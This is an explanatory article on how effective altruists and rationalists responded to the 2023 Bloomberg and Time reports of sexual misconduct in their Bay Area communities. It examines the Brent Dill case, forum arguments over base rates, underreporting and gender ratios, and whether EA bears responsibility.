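# How effective altruists and rationalists responded to Ellen Huet's 2023 Bloomberg investigation

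## What Bloomberg and Time reported

On 7 March 2023, Bloomberg Businessweek published Ellen Huet's investigation, *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*. It covered the overlapping communities of effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and several women in the article alleged sexual misconduct by men in those communities. Time magazine had published similar allegations about effective altruism a month earlier. Members of these communities argued over both articles on their own websites, and staff who handle misconduct reports for effective altruism's central organisation also made statements.

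### The communities

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some members give to charities they judge unusually effective, and others choose careers on the same basis. Their causes include global poverty, farm animal welfare and the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. Time counted more than 6,000 attendees at EA's main conferences in 2022 and at least 371 chapters in over 40 countries. In a 2020 survey, more than 70% of members were men. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which was part of Effective Ventures in 2023, runs the conferences and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its community health team receives reports of misconduct and can bar people from CEA's events.

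The rationalist community is made up of people around the website LessWrong and related groups who try to reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong in 2009, has argued since the early 2000s that hostile AI could destroy humanity within decades, and many rationalists share the worry. Two Berkeley organisations grew up around these ideas: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches AI safety (how to keep advanced AI from harming people), and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which began as a MIRI spin-off and runs workshops on clear thinking.

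In the Bay Area, the rationalist and effective altruist communities overlapped heavily with each other and with the AI industry. Members worked together, invested in one another's companies, shared houses and dated each other, sometimes in polyamorous relationships. A woman who complained about a man in these communities might be complaining about a housemate, a colleague or someone with a say over her next job.

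EA was already under scrutiny. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in late 2022, and prosecutors had charged its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known patron, with fraud.

### Huet's investigation

Huet began with Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who at 14 read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction about a scientifically minded boy wizard. Joseph felt out of place at her Massachusetts high school, and the story led her to Yudkowsky's other writing, then to rationalism and EA, and eventually to the Bay Area.

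*Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, an EA Forum post that links to the article for discussion, includes long extracts about Joseph's experience. She heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, and when she asked about them, her peers dismissed them as small character flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later dated an AI researcher who, she alleges, committed sexual misconduct against her, and she reported it to the San Francisco police. By her account, the allegation split the community, and some people questioned her mental health to discredit her. She moved to Canada and continued working in AI there.

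Huet drew the article's main argument from accounts like this. She argued that opportunists used the prospect of doom to excuse abuse. If you believe that everyone may die within 20 years and that a small group of people might prevent it, almost any harm done inside the group looks small next to the work. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist who left a mathematics doctorate at Berkeley after coming to take the danger seriously, told Huet that people in that frame of mind can be talked into "all sorts of crazy stuff". Huet also blamed the community's confidence in its own reasoning. According to Huet, many members believed that rationality led them to better conclusions than other people reached and made ordinary moral codes obsolete. Some called outsiders "NPCs", after the non-player characters in the background of video games.

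Huet interviewed eight women at all levels of the community, who described a background of casual misogyny. One writer recalled a prominent rationalist telling her that she was a "5-year-old in a hot 20-year-old's body". Women in the scene often dated much older men, and polyamory was widespread. Huet did not call either norm harmful in itself, but several women said that influential older men used both to get more partners. Five women alleged that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. Some of these women spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

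Women who reported misconduct to the police or to community mediators told Huet that others branded them as trouble and shut them out while protecting the men. Rochelle Shen, a startup founder, said that a woman mediating a misconduct allegation had repeatedly asked her to think of the man's career and the consequences for the community. Another woman alleged sexual abuse by a prominent AI researcher. She said that after she confronted him, employers withdrew job offers, conferences cancelled her talks, and people told her that allegations of misconduct were holding back AI safety. She said one person suggested that she kill herself. Angela Pang, who said that someone in the community had assaulted her, said, "Everyone believed me, but them believing it wasn't enough."

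Huet wrote that harassment and abuse were "distressingly common" in the scene. Eight interviews are good evidence that such things happened and that women in different positions met similar reactions. But they can't show how common harassment and abuse were, and LessWrong users soon focused on this limitation.

Much of the article concerned mental health crises rather than sexual misconduct. Huet recounted the experience of Jessica Taylor, a MIRI employee whose job sometimes involved imagining the worst suffering an AI might inflict on people. In 2017 Taylor spent three weeks in hospital with delusions that she was "intrinsically evil" and had destroyed much of the world with demonic powers. Taylor had written about this herself on LessWrong. She acknowledged taking psychedelics for therapeutic reasons, but also blamed her job, in which nightmare scenarios and real life had blurred together.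 Huet reported similar episodes among several people around Taylor, and two suicides, in 2018 and 2021. These people often lived together and gathered around MIRI or CFAR staff. They held "debugging" sessions, in which they interrogated one another to expose faults in their thinking, and some used psychedelics to take this further.

The reporting also covered funding. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky explained in a blog post why he now wanted to work on preventing an AI catastrophe. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its grants for longtermist causes, those concerned with the far future, grew from $2 million to over $100 million between 2015 and 2021. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave MIRI another $5 million, and Bankman-Fried set up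 a fund for longtermist causes that was to spend $100 million a year.

Alongside these sums, Huet reported the doubts of Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of CEA, who said she had never been clear how anyone could tell whether their work was making AI safer. Hesketh-Rowe thought people deferred to high-status members because agreeing with them got you into "the cool kids group". Her account gives the argument about excuses some support, because "he's important to the work" is hard to check when nobody can measure progress. But Huet's evidence that people reasoned this way about particular men comes from the women's recollections, not from the funding figures.

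Huet ended her article with the paper clip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal, making paper clips, at the expense of everything else. She wrote that AI safety researchers all know the story but that few of them see how closely their own single-mindedness resembles the AI's.

### The Brent Dill case

Only one accused man's case was documented by an institution itself. Huet reported that in 2018 two former partners accused Brent Dill, a rationalist who had done paid and volunteer work for CFAR, of abusing them during their relationships. Both had been 19 and Dill about twice that age. They said he had used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme BDSM far beyond what they were comfortable with. A CFAR committee responded by circulating a summary of its investigation into earlier claims against Dill, which largely cleared him. The committee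 called Dill "an important community hub and driver" and wrote that CFAR should see him as an ally. After an outcry, CFAR apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned Dill from its events. Dill did not respond to Huet's requests for comment.

That account condenses more than a year of events, which CFAR later described in detail. In January 2018 one of Dill's former partners brought allegations of abuse to the Alumni Community Disputes Council, a panel of three volunteers, one of them on CFAR's staff, who advised on who could attend CFAR's events. In April the panel recommended against a ban. CFAR's leaders agreed without having seen the allegations, which the panel had left out of its report to protect privacy. CFAR later concluded that the rest of the report "largely read like a pro-Brent press release" and that its leaders should have noticed this.

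Three Medium posts made accusations against Dill public that September, and the panel emailed its summary to people in the community. Two days later, CFAR disbanded the panel and issued an apology that listed what was wrong with the email. The panel had used the accuser's name, presented advice on the narrow question of whether to keep Dill out of CFAR's spaces as something like a verdict on him and on every accusation against him, and falsely claimed to know already about everything in the Medium posts. The ban on Dill was provisional at this stage, pending a better process, and CFAR said it implied no judgment.

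CFAR gave its judgment about six months later, in the longer account that also contains the words "terribly inadequate". It called the allegations credible and said it believed that Dill had "physically, sexually, and emotionally abused at least two of his partners". CFAR knew of no serious harm that had resulted from Dill's dealings with the organisation itself, but many people had told it that they met Dill at a CFAR event or trusted him more because they saw him at one. CFAR also said that letting Dill help at a 2017 programme for high school students was an obvious error, as many of its staff already found his behaviour manipulative.

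At least one person has publicly defended Dill. In *Brent Dill*, the pseudonymous writer Defender (2026) maintains that everyone close to the matter accepts Dill's version of events, but that nobody who knows the full story will stand behind it in public. This is weak evidence compared with an organisation's detailed admission of its own failures.

### Time's report

Time published its article on 3 February 2023, according to *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. The Vox writer, a member of the EA community, called the stories "horrifying and infuriating".

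Seven women connected to EA told Time of misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Time interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts with others involved in the incidents, with people the women had confided in soon afterwards, and against documents and screenshots from the time. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the Bay Area, and some took place in three other states and abroad. One woman said she travelled to Britain for a job interview and found that the influential man who had arranged it expected her to stay in his home, where he made a sexual remark to her.

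The women held EA itself partly responsible. They pointed to its mostly male membership, the close ties between its members' professional and private lives, its polyamorous subculture and its overlap with rationalist groups. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan said that men at informal EA gatherings had tried three times in one year to persuade her to join polyamorous groups, and had shamed or pressured her when she declined. In November 2022, she wrote on the EA Forum that EA's culture was hostile to women. One commenter called the post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and she later took it down.

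Time illustrated the movement's habits of thought with an example from a shared house in San Francisco, where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. A woman accused a man who helped to run the house of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The residents opened a shared document to decide what to do. One of them wrote that perhaps 1% to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and calculated that anyone in the house had a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible". The arithmetic is sound enough, since a small chance per person adds up over many housemates, but it applies to housemates in general and doesn't take into account the woman's accusation against this man.

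Julia Wise of CEA told Time that there had been cases of sexual harassment in the community, but asked how anyone could tell a community problem from "a Bay Area problem". EA has no membership roll or official leadership, so it is hard to say who belongs to it. The women replied that EA was worse than other places, because people who see themselves as saving humanity can use that as a moral shield.

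### Shared sources and different headlines

Joseph, Gopalakrishnan and Shen appear in both articles, so Time's seven women and Bloomberg's eight overlap. Huet credited the work of Charlotte Alter, who reported the story for Time. Joseph told both magazines about a dinner she attended at 22, where a man about twice her age defended sexual relationships between adults and minors. Time described the man as connected to EA, while Huet placed him in the rationalist sphere. Both labels may well be right, but someone who read only one article would blame a different community depending on which one they read.

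Time named effective altruism in its headline, along with the women's charge that it had "a Toxic Culture of Sexual Harassment and Abuse". Bloomberg's online headline, "The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession", mentioned neither EA nor abuse. The headline in the 13 March print edition referred to an obsession with "the AI Apocalypse", and a line beneath it called EA's philosophy part of a "wider web" of tech industry thinking, money, communal living and alleged abuse. The online version's web address, however, reads "effective altruism's problems go beyond Sam Bankman-Fried", which presents the article as a story about EA after FTX.

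EA Forum users wrote their own titles when they linked to the two reports. The linkpost for Time's report was titled *EA, sexual harassment, and abuse*. The title for Huet's referred to abuse in "LessWrong and rationalist communities" and didn't mention EA, although Huet had written about both.

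## The LessWrong thread and the argument over base rates

A user called whistleblower67 linked to Huet's article on LessWrong the day it came out, quoted long extracts, and wrote, "Damning allegations; but I expect this forum to respond with minimization and denial." Users left 72 comments, and several argued over whether this prediction had come true.

On the EA Forum, a user called titotal wrote that LessWrong users had voted the post's karma (the score that affects how visible a post is) down to 0, and called this "completely unwarranted". Another user, Lumpyproletariat, wished EA Forum users had done the same. Lumpyproletariat thought that LessWrong had discussed these cases at length when they first came to light, and that the worst time to reopen them was when a journalist had written a misleading article to hurt the community.

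### What LessWrong users said

Vaniver, who had moderated the site, took the prediction as an accusation and questioned whether past responses to such cases amounted to "minimization or denial." Some of the extracts concerned Jessica Taylor's breakdown. Vaniver had read a draft of Taylor's post about it and encouraged her to publish it on LessWrong, where it was controversial but people took it seriously. The only accused man named in the extracts was Brent Dill, and Vaniver had later banned him from the site.

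Vaniver added that the ban was for patterns of argument and misbehaviour related to the allegations, not directly for the allegations themselves. Vaniver thought a website should be more open than a party or a workshop, and argued that the original Oxford English Dictionary accepted letters from murderers in asylums and LessWrong could do the same, even if such people shouldn't be free. In Vaniver's view, event organisers were responsible for keeping people safe in person.

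This is a fair answer on Taylor and Dill. But Vaniver was replying to the extracts and declined to click through to the article. The count of one named man also means little, because it doesn't show how many of the other cases LessWrong had already dealt with.

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that she had never experienced anything "even remotely adjacent to sexual misconduct" in the community. She said this might be because she wasn't young and attractive, but thought it more likely that the article was extremely biased. Someone replied that abusers pick vulnerable, isolated people and can be charming to everyone else, so you can work with one every day and notice nothing. Kosoy's experience also doesn't rule out a high rate of misconduct, because even if one woman in five had experienced it, the other four could truthfully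 write what she wrote.

whistleblower67 came back to the thread and called the comments "horrifying". She said she was an AI researcher who visited LessWrong for its work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. She had experienced abuse in these communities herself, which made the reaction more painful, and she no longer wanted to use the site. "This is how women get driven out of AI," she wrote. David Kristoffersson called for compassion. Another user was blunter: "It is appropriate to minimize things which are in fact minimal."

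That user argued that the community had already discussed most of the incidents, and that new press coverage didn't show it had handled them badly. The user made an exception for Joseph's allegation that the man from the dinner had followed her home and insisted on staying, and wanted someone to investigate it. For the rest, the user advised, "We're all Bayesians here, so look at the base rates." On the EA Forum, whistleblower67 later acknowledged that some "sane" comments had appeared on LessWrong, though much later than the others.

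### Many true stories

A base rate is how common something is in a comparison population. To a Bayesian, evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. So the advice amounted to asking whether a journalist would be any more likely to find eight women with stories like these in an unusually bad community than in an ordinary one.

Users on both sites linked to an essay about this problem, Scott Alexander's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), published on his blog Slate Star Codex. It opens with a long list of news stories about cardiologists who performed hundreds of unnecessary operations for money, groped their staff, or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. Together, the stories make the profession look corrupt. Alexander then says that he chose cardiologists almost at random, after one of them yelled at him, and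 that he knows of no evidence that they are less ethical than people in any other profession.

Alexander borrowed the other half of the title from Alyssa Vance, who had described a "Chinese robber fallacy", in which you attack one group over a problem that other groups have just as badly. There are more than a billion Chinese people. If one in a thousand is a robber, somebody who dislikes the Chinese can produce a million true examples without showing that Chinese people rob more than anyone else. Most people know not to judge a group by one example, but Alexander warned that a million examples may be no better if you don't know the size of the group. He also asked whether people who hear lurid stories about harassment in Silicon Valley know if the rate is higher than in similar industries, or if it is rising.

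titotal thought that people were stretching the essay too far. A pile of bad stories doesn't prove that a group is worse than average, but it doesn't prove that the group is average either. titotal could easily imagine the Catholic Church sending round the same link after the first reports of abuse by priests. Besides, average was the wrong target. The community should aim for excellence, and its poor response to several of the incidents was strong evidence that it had fallen short.

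Lumpyproletariat agreed with the point about excellence but still argued that if a journalist would write the same article whether abuse was half as common or twice as common, the article gives readers no reason to change their minds about how common it is. titotal replied that without evidence that rationalists handled harassment unusually well, readers should assume they were average, which left room to improve. titotal added that the stories were useful whatever the rate because they described how misconduct happened.

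Alexander's argument works when a group is so large, or a kind of wrongdoing so common, that a reporter will never run out of examples. EA has only thousands of members, but harassment is very common. *EA sexual harassment* (Young, 2026) quotes an EA Forum comment about a Slate Star Codex survey in which 57% of women in EA, and 61% of other women, reported sexual harassment outside work at some point in their lives. At work, the figures were 18% and 20%. At those rates, any circle with a few hundred women will include many who could report harassment, though not all of it by men in that circle.

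So Huet's interviews are weak evidence that the Bay Area scene was worse than others. They are still some evidence, because allegations like these are somewhat more likely where misconduct is common. And the base-rate argument doesn't apply to the women's accounts of what happened after they complained. If a mediator kept urging a woman to think of the man's career, that was a failure however rare the original offence was.

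### Cases that nobody reports

Some EA Forum users thought the comparison with base rates was misleading in the other direction. Jason argued that many commenters had overlooked an "iceberg effect". Few survivors of sexual assault report it to any authority, and fewer still will talk to a reporter. Some tell nobody, or only a therapist. Others don't want to relive it, fear that the abuser will recognise them, worry about harming EA's work, or would rather not have strangers on a forum dissect what happened to them. News organisations also have limited money to look for cases. Jason compared this with drunk driving, where the police catch very few offences. A first arrest might be a one-off, but by the third you can be fairly sure that the driver often drives drunk.

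Ivy Mazzola found it patronising to suggest that people who disagreed hadn't thought of this. She had reported men herself and supported other women who did, but nothing in her experience suggested that EA was worse than other communities. She was tired of seeing positive accounts from women count for less than shocking ones, and linked to Alexander's essay for the opposite hypothesis. She wanted people to wait for better data.

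Daniel Glasscock answered more directly that underreporting affects the comparison groups too. If only one case in ten comes to light everywhere, the true total is ten times the known total everywhere, and the ranking of communities stays the same. The iceberg effect means there were probably more cases than Time and Bloomberg found, but it doesn't show that a community is worse than others unless its members report less often than people elsewhere.

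That might well be true here. Suppose that 4% of the women in one community experience misconduct in a given year and one in ten of them reports it, while in another community 2% experience it and one in five reports it. The reported rate would be 0.4% in both, although misconduct is twice as common in the first. Women in the Bay Area had reasons to keep quiet, as Huet's sources had described. One EA Forum commenter also pointed out that women who had experienced harassment or assault might have left, and that others had heard the rumours and never joined. A survey of current members, like the one Young quoted, would miss both groups. That survey also covered women's whole lives, so it can't show how men in EA behaved.

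The same difficulty affects a later comparison with universities. In 2022 CEA's community health team said it had handled about 19 cases of interpersonal harm the year before. Young judged that three to six of them clearly involved sexual misconduct, and divided by an estimated 4,700 to 10,000 members to get a rate of 0.03% to 0.13% a year. The offices at Harvard, Stanford and MIT that handle complaints of sex discrimination, including harassment, received reports at a rate of about 0.6% to 2% a year and opened formal investigations at a rate of 0.09% to 0.17%.

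On those figures EA looks no worse than the universities, and possibly better. But a campus office serves people who study and often live in one place, while CEA's team serves a scattered movement whose members may not think to tell it about something that happened at a house party. A low number of reports can mean that people behave well or that victims stay silent, and Young accepted that either could explain EA's figures. After Durham University in England made sexual assault easier to report, for example, it ranked at or near the top of British universities for reported assaults for several years. CEA had tried to find out more in 2023 through about 40 interviews and an analysis of survey data, but Young could find no published results.

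### The gender ratio

A commenter called pmk, who posted on both sites, gave a reason, independent of anyone's reports, to expect more harassment per woman in a mostly male group. If 1% of men harass women, a group of 1,000 people that is 10% women has nine harassers and 100 women. A group of the same size with equal numbers of men and women has five harassers and 500 women, so the first group has nine times as many harassers per woman.

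About a third of EA members are women, far more than ten per cent, so the same calculation gives a much smaller difference for EA.

| Share of women | Men | Harassers (1% of men) | Women | Harassers per 100 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 9 | 100 | 9 |
| One third | 667 | 6.7 | 333 | 2 |
| Half | 500 | 5 | 500 | 1 |

A woman in EA would therefore face twice the risk she would face in an evenly balanced group. This assumes that each harasser targets the same number of women however few there are, so the same amount of harassment falls on fewer women. If he instead harasses a fixed share of the women he meets, he has fewer victims in a mostly male group, and a woman's risk depends only on the number of harassers. A group with 10% women would have nine harassers, compared with five in a balanced group, making a woman's risk 1.8 times as high. EA would have 6.7 compared with five,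 making her risk about a third higher.

Both versions also assume that men in these communities are as likely as men elsewhere to harass women, and that they do it only within the group. pmk thought the first assumption might be wrong in either direction. Men in EA and rationalist circles might be socially clumsy or more willing to break norms, but they might also be too shy to make advances, or hold themselves to higher moral standards.

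The EA Forum user pmk objected to treating effective altruists and rationalists as one group. pmk said EA's ratio of men to women was about the same as at pmk's climbing gym, where nobody assumed that terrible things were going on under the surface, but put the rationalists at nine men to one woman. At that ratio, even if rationalist men misbehaved only a third as often as other men, each woman would still face three times the usual amount of misconduct. But pmk disliked this sort of public guesswork because readers would mistake it for knowledge. Another commenter, Kenny, agreed that it was too easy to invent reasons for whichever conclusion you liked. pmk's calculation is a good reason not to assume that women in these communities faced only the average risk, but it can't replace a measurement.

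### Whether to investigate

Joseph Miller argued on LessWrong that people were treating compatible claims as if they conflicted. The article might be unfair, like much other press coverage of the community. The community might already have addressed the specific allegations, and there might be no good evidence that its rate of abuse was above average. It could still be worth finding out the rate, which nobody seemed to have done, and a high rate was "somewhat likely" given the gender ratio. Whatever the rate was, the community could and should do much better than average. Miller wasn't sure of every claim, but thought people were using the earlier ones as an excuse to ignore the later ones.

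A user called lc replied with a parody, which said there was no good evidence that staff of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party, abused children more often than anyone else, but that the DNC should surely look into it, since it ought to aim for less child abuse than average. lc was referring to a notorious internet conspiracy theory about child trafficking. lc argued that people choose such accusations because they are disturbing and hard to disprove, and that if the DNC investigated itself, it would waste its money and make the rumour more believable whatever it found.

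Miller conceded that a public investigation would probably hurt the rationalists' reputation and that there weren't grounds for a high-profile external one, but thought a discreet one might be possible. The important difference was the evidence. Another user said that for the parallel to hold, several children would have to say independently that DNC staff had trafficked them and used Democratic ideas to justify it.

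This is a good reply to lc. Conspiracy theorists made up the DNC story, whereas the women in the article described their own experiences, and CFAR itself had concluded that the allegations against Dill were credible. lc was right that an inquiry has downsides, but they are a reason to design it carefully, and an anonymous survey could estimate a rate without judging any individual.

People in EA were still arguing in 2026 about whether it matters how their harassment rate compares with the average. Replying to Young, a commenter called Fran, who organises events, said she would rather spend her time making them safer than working out whether their level of harassment was normal. She agreed that a base rate was worth knowing. If 10% of people at a typical event experienced harassment and the figure at her events was 40%, or 0.2%, she would want to know why. If it was 8%, she would give the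 comparison a paragraph in her report and spend the rest on what was going wrong and what to do about it. She argued that EA shouldn't judge itself by the average on harassment, since it doesn't tell its members to stop giving once they give more than average.

Another commenter, calebp, liked the comparison with events but thought baselines still mattered, because critics often say that some easy and obvious precaution would have prevented an incident. If other well-meaning communities don't take that precaution, or take it and do no better, it is harder to insist that EA should have solved the problem, and the problem may be unusually difficult.

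## The EA Forum thread: missing context, responsibility and the comparison with Time

On the EA Forum, *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* drew 139 comments, nearly twice as many as the linkpost on LessWrong. Few commenters disputed the women's accounts. The commenters argued mostly about facts that Huet had left out, and about whether effective altruists were responsible for events that many commenters said had happened among rationalists.

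### Dates, bans and consequences

CatGoddess, who knew both communities in the Bay Area first-hand, found the article so misleading that it was hard not to see it as deliberate. Huet gave no dates for most of the incidents, although many had happened years before, so readers would assume that such incidents were still happening. They would also assume that the men had faced no consequences and that people still respected them. But Dill, for example, wasn't allowed into the group house where CatGoddess lived. CatGoddess thought it was probably good for people to know what had happened, but saw no evidence for conclusions about the present, such as the idea that AI alignment was a toxic field to work in.

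Some of this criticism is fair, since Huet gave Joseph's age at the dinner but not the year, and she didn't date the assault Angela Pang alleged. But she dated Jessica Taylor's breakdown to 2017 and the accusations against Dill to 2018, and she reported that CFAR had banned him. CatGoddess also got a date wrong, writing that to their knowledge no MIRI researcher had suffered a psychotic break in about a decade. Someone pointed out that Taylor's had happened only about six years earlier, and that Taylor had said at least two other former MIRI employees had experienced psychosis more recently.

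A user called fenneko, who normally read the Forum without commenting, went through the article passage by passage in a comment that scored 181. Some corrections were small. For example, Huet had described the investor Peter Thiel as a fixture on the edges of the rationalist scene in 2013, and fenneko thought he was by now more of an opponent. fenneko also raised questions that Huet hadn't answered, including whom else Joseph told when she reported the AI researcher she had dated, and whether his employer or funders knew and kept him on anyway. fenneko also asked how Huet chose her eight women and whether she left out any who disagreed.

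By fenneko's count, the communities had officially shut out at least two of the accused men. In the other cases, it wasn't clear to fenneko what anyone could have done beyond shunning the man. Thousands of people had passed through these communities over more than a decade, and fenneko wasn't convinced that the incidents pointed to anything worse than "humans are gonna human".

One reply explained why the two bans were weak evidence. A woman is more willing to let a reporter print details that identify a man if her community has already taken her side. If people attacked her for complaining, she has more to fear. Suppose a community handles five cases well and five badly, and only the women in the first five agree to identifying details. A reader who looks up the traceable cases will find that the community handled them all well, and will learn nothing about the other five.

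Another user thought there might be other reasons for leaving names out. Some women might never have told the community, and others might have had its support but still want to use an old case as proof of a problem. That's possible, but the inference still fails because the traceable cases aren't a fair sample, whatever the reasons.

The need for anonymity may also explain some of the missing context. A commenter in touch with some of Huet's sources said those sources felt able to speak because they had left these circles and built other networks. Some had tried to speak up before, and people had shut them down so harshly that they didn't want to be recognised now. Publishing a date, an employer and a list of who knew would answer fenneko's questions, but in a scene this small it might also identify the woman. Even so, the user who had explained the selection problem agreed that Huet should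 have given each man's position in the community, both at the time and now.

Commenters disagreed about Dill's case even though its facts were public. A user called sapphire thought critics of the article understated how much support accused men still had, and pointed out that CFAR had stood by Dill until there was an outcry. fenneko agreed that this reflected very badly on CFAR's leaders, but remembered almost everyone outside CFAR wanting Dill gone, and asked whether that should make people think worse of the community or better. Someone replied that they should think worse of it, because many of the people who had shown bad judgment kept their positions. These views can both be right, since the public reaction reflects well on the wider community, but a woman with a complaint has to take it to whoever is in charge.

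### The man who was supposed to be excluded

Huet hadn't named the other man whom fenneko counted as shut out. In 2020, he was invited to speak at an online meetup despite a ban from similar events, and the talk went ahead. The organiser later apologised. One commenter said that people had treated him as a "missing stair", a term for someone whom insiders know to avoid but newcomers aren't warned about. Another replied that the bans on him had never been secret, but that organisers in other countries didn't follow Bay Area disputes and nobody had a system for telling them. In a further reply, someone questioned the claim that the bans had never been secret, since a public notice of one had given only part of his name.

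sapphire also reposted a statement, about a year old, in which a senior CFAR figure apologised for her part in his exclusion. She wrote that she and others had resented his criticism of them and their organisations, and that this had influenced how they treated him. She now opposed warning adults off talking to particular people, and wanted him back in the community, including as a speaker at meetups. A commenter thought this was exactly the wrong direction. Someone else defended her on the grounds that rationalists shouldn't cast people out for raising uncomfortable truths.

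Her statement dealt with his arguments and manner in conversation, not sexual misconduct, so it doesn't show whether she believed those allegations. But together with the meetup, it makes "banned" less reassuring than CatGoddess and fenneko had made it sound. A ban applied only to events run by whoever imposed it, and other people could overlook it or argue against it.

Commenters disagreed about whether to name him. fenneko had named him a month earlier, in the thread about Time's report, after matching details in the article to an old Twitter thread. A user called David objected, and fenneko removed the name and advised someone else to do the same. After Bloomberg's article, fenneko named him again. The same stories were now appearing in several places without mention of his exclusion, and the information was easy to find elsewhere.

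One commenter thought that some people wanted names to keep dangerous men out of events, while the accusers seemed to want the names in the article to stay private. The 2020 invitation supports the first group, because an organiser can't turn away someone he has never heard of. But organisers can share names among themselves without posting them on a public forum. Huet said many of the women asked her not to name the men because they feared retaliation, and a commenter who works out a name takes that choice away from them. Matching details across articles can also point to the wrong person.

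### Whether EA had to answer for it

In a long comment, Ivy Mazzola asked readers to remember above all that rationalists and effective altruists are different. She wrote that the reports were years old and had much more to do with rationalists than with effective altruists. She also thought that people were reading the article as a guide to whether EA was safe, but that Huet had written it to inform outsiders about the rationalists' past.

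Another commenter asked the moderators to pin a note at the top of the thread sending readers to LessWrong to discuss the rationalists. The commenter worried that people would assume EA was involved just because the post was on the EA Forum, and would take the pace of the comments as a sign of its importance. EA, in this commenter's view, shouldn't have to "pay penance" for things that had little to do with it. Lumpyproletariat agreed, but the commenter later dropped the request, saying that the top comment already served that purpose. Someone who identified as a rationalist wrote that rationalists could look after themselves, and that EA should concentrate on behaviour in its own spaces.

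Pang gave this side some support, since she blamed rationalist culture far more than CEA. But other women said the article matched what they had seen in EA. One said she dealt only with effective altruists, not rationalists, and that casual sexism in EA had demoralised her. She hadn't experienced sexual harassment, but Huet's examples of how men talked about women felt "very familiar". These included a man who compared a writer to a five-year-old and a man who introduced a woman to another man as "perfect ratbait", meaning bait for rationalists. fenneko thanked her and said much of the frustration behind the long comment came from not knowing whose work was safe to share or promote.

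A second woman said that high-status men in both communities, outside the Bay Area, had used the idea of saving the world to exploit her. She thought the institutions were at fault, not just a few bad individuals. These two accounts didn't come from a systematic survey, so they can't show how common such experiences were, but they do show that the behaviour wasn't confined to rationalist gatherings.

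Huet's article also contained evidence of this. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan complained that at EA meetups, men who already had partners lectured her on why monogamy was outdated. An annual EA summit took place at a rationalist group house in 2013. Open Philanthropy, an EA funder, had given money to MIRI. The bans also count against a clean separation, because a man whom EA's organisers had to bar from their events was close enough to EA to want to attend them.

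Commenters also discussed Huet's reporting on the prestige of AI safety. A former community member had told Huet that people who were "smart enough or quantitative enough" felt pressure to drop everything else and work on it. SoniaAlbrecht, who was part of what she called the biggest EA hub for AI safety, said she had felt a lot of pressure to leave other causes, but that the conversations were respectful and nobody looked down on her. Another user replied with an extract from a Vox article about a draft scoring system that circulated at CEA in 2019. The system would have rated people at EA conferences by their expected long-term value to the movement. Someone with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and people working on global poverty or climate change would have scored lower than people working on AI or for EA organisations.

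SoniaAlbrecht pointed out that CEA had discarded the proposal, and that the scores for different fields might not have been meant to measure intelligence. Still, Huet's main argument was that people excused men whose work seemed important enough. The proposal shows that staff at EA's central organisation had at least considered ranking people by importance, with AI near the top, so this way of thinking wasn't limited to the rationalists.

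Mazzola was right that EA couldn't be responsible for everything in the article, such as the CFAR panel that cleared Dill, which EA didn't run. But EA shares members, houses and money with the rationalist movement, so it can't disregard that movement's problems, especially since a newcomer invited to dinner may not know which of the two groups invited her.

### Joseph's dinner in Time and in Bloomberg

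One reader, who had been very critical of Time, called Huet's article "so much more damning than the Time article" because it gave disturbing details where Time had described people's feelings. The reader used the dinner that Joseph described to both magazines as an example.

According to Time, it took place in 2018, when Joseph was still at college and starting out in AI research. Someone had introduced her to a prominent man in the field. She said he argued that "pedophilic relationships between very young women and older men" were a good way to pass on knowledge, and she sensed he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed to Time that Joseph had talked about it.

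In Bloomberg's version, people had encouraged Joseph to meet the man because he was well connected. She said he defended sex between adult men and a 12-year-old girl as normal. Then he followed her home, insisted on staying and slept on her living room floor. She felt unsafe until he left in the morning.

The reader noticed that Time had written "women", which made "pedophilic" look like the wrong word, though it clearly fits when the girl is 12. Time had also left out the night at Joseph's home, and the reader thought it gave no sign that the dinner might be connected with work. That last complaint is a little harsh, as Time did say that the man was prominent in the field she was entering. The two versions are compatible. Bloomberg's makes the evening sound much more threatening, but only Time's includes the roommate, which makes the account easier to believe.

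Someone replied that CEA had probably barred this man from its events for the past five years, and that effective altruists who weren't rationalists didn't need to do more soul-searching than they already were. The reader was relieved and wished Huet had mentioned it. Another commenter answered that mentioning it would have defeated her purpose. A long-time LessWrong user said that each new article brought up the same events again, newer users demanded a reckoning, and older ones tried to explain the history.

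Five years before the article would be early 2018, close to the dinner, so the ban may have come before or after it. Either way, the ban wouldn't have protected Joseph at a private meal. In the Time thread, fenneko had guessed that if Joseph had mentioned the man to people in EA, most would have told her not to go. But the people she did speak to encouraged her.

fenneko had made a similar complaint about Time, which hadn't mentioned that CEA could ban people from its events or that it kept a record of accusations. fenneko compared EA to a college, which can expel a student but can't stop him renting a house nearby. The comparison helps CEA, since it shows how little an organisation can do about private life. It also means that a list of bans can't settle whether women were safe.

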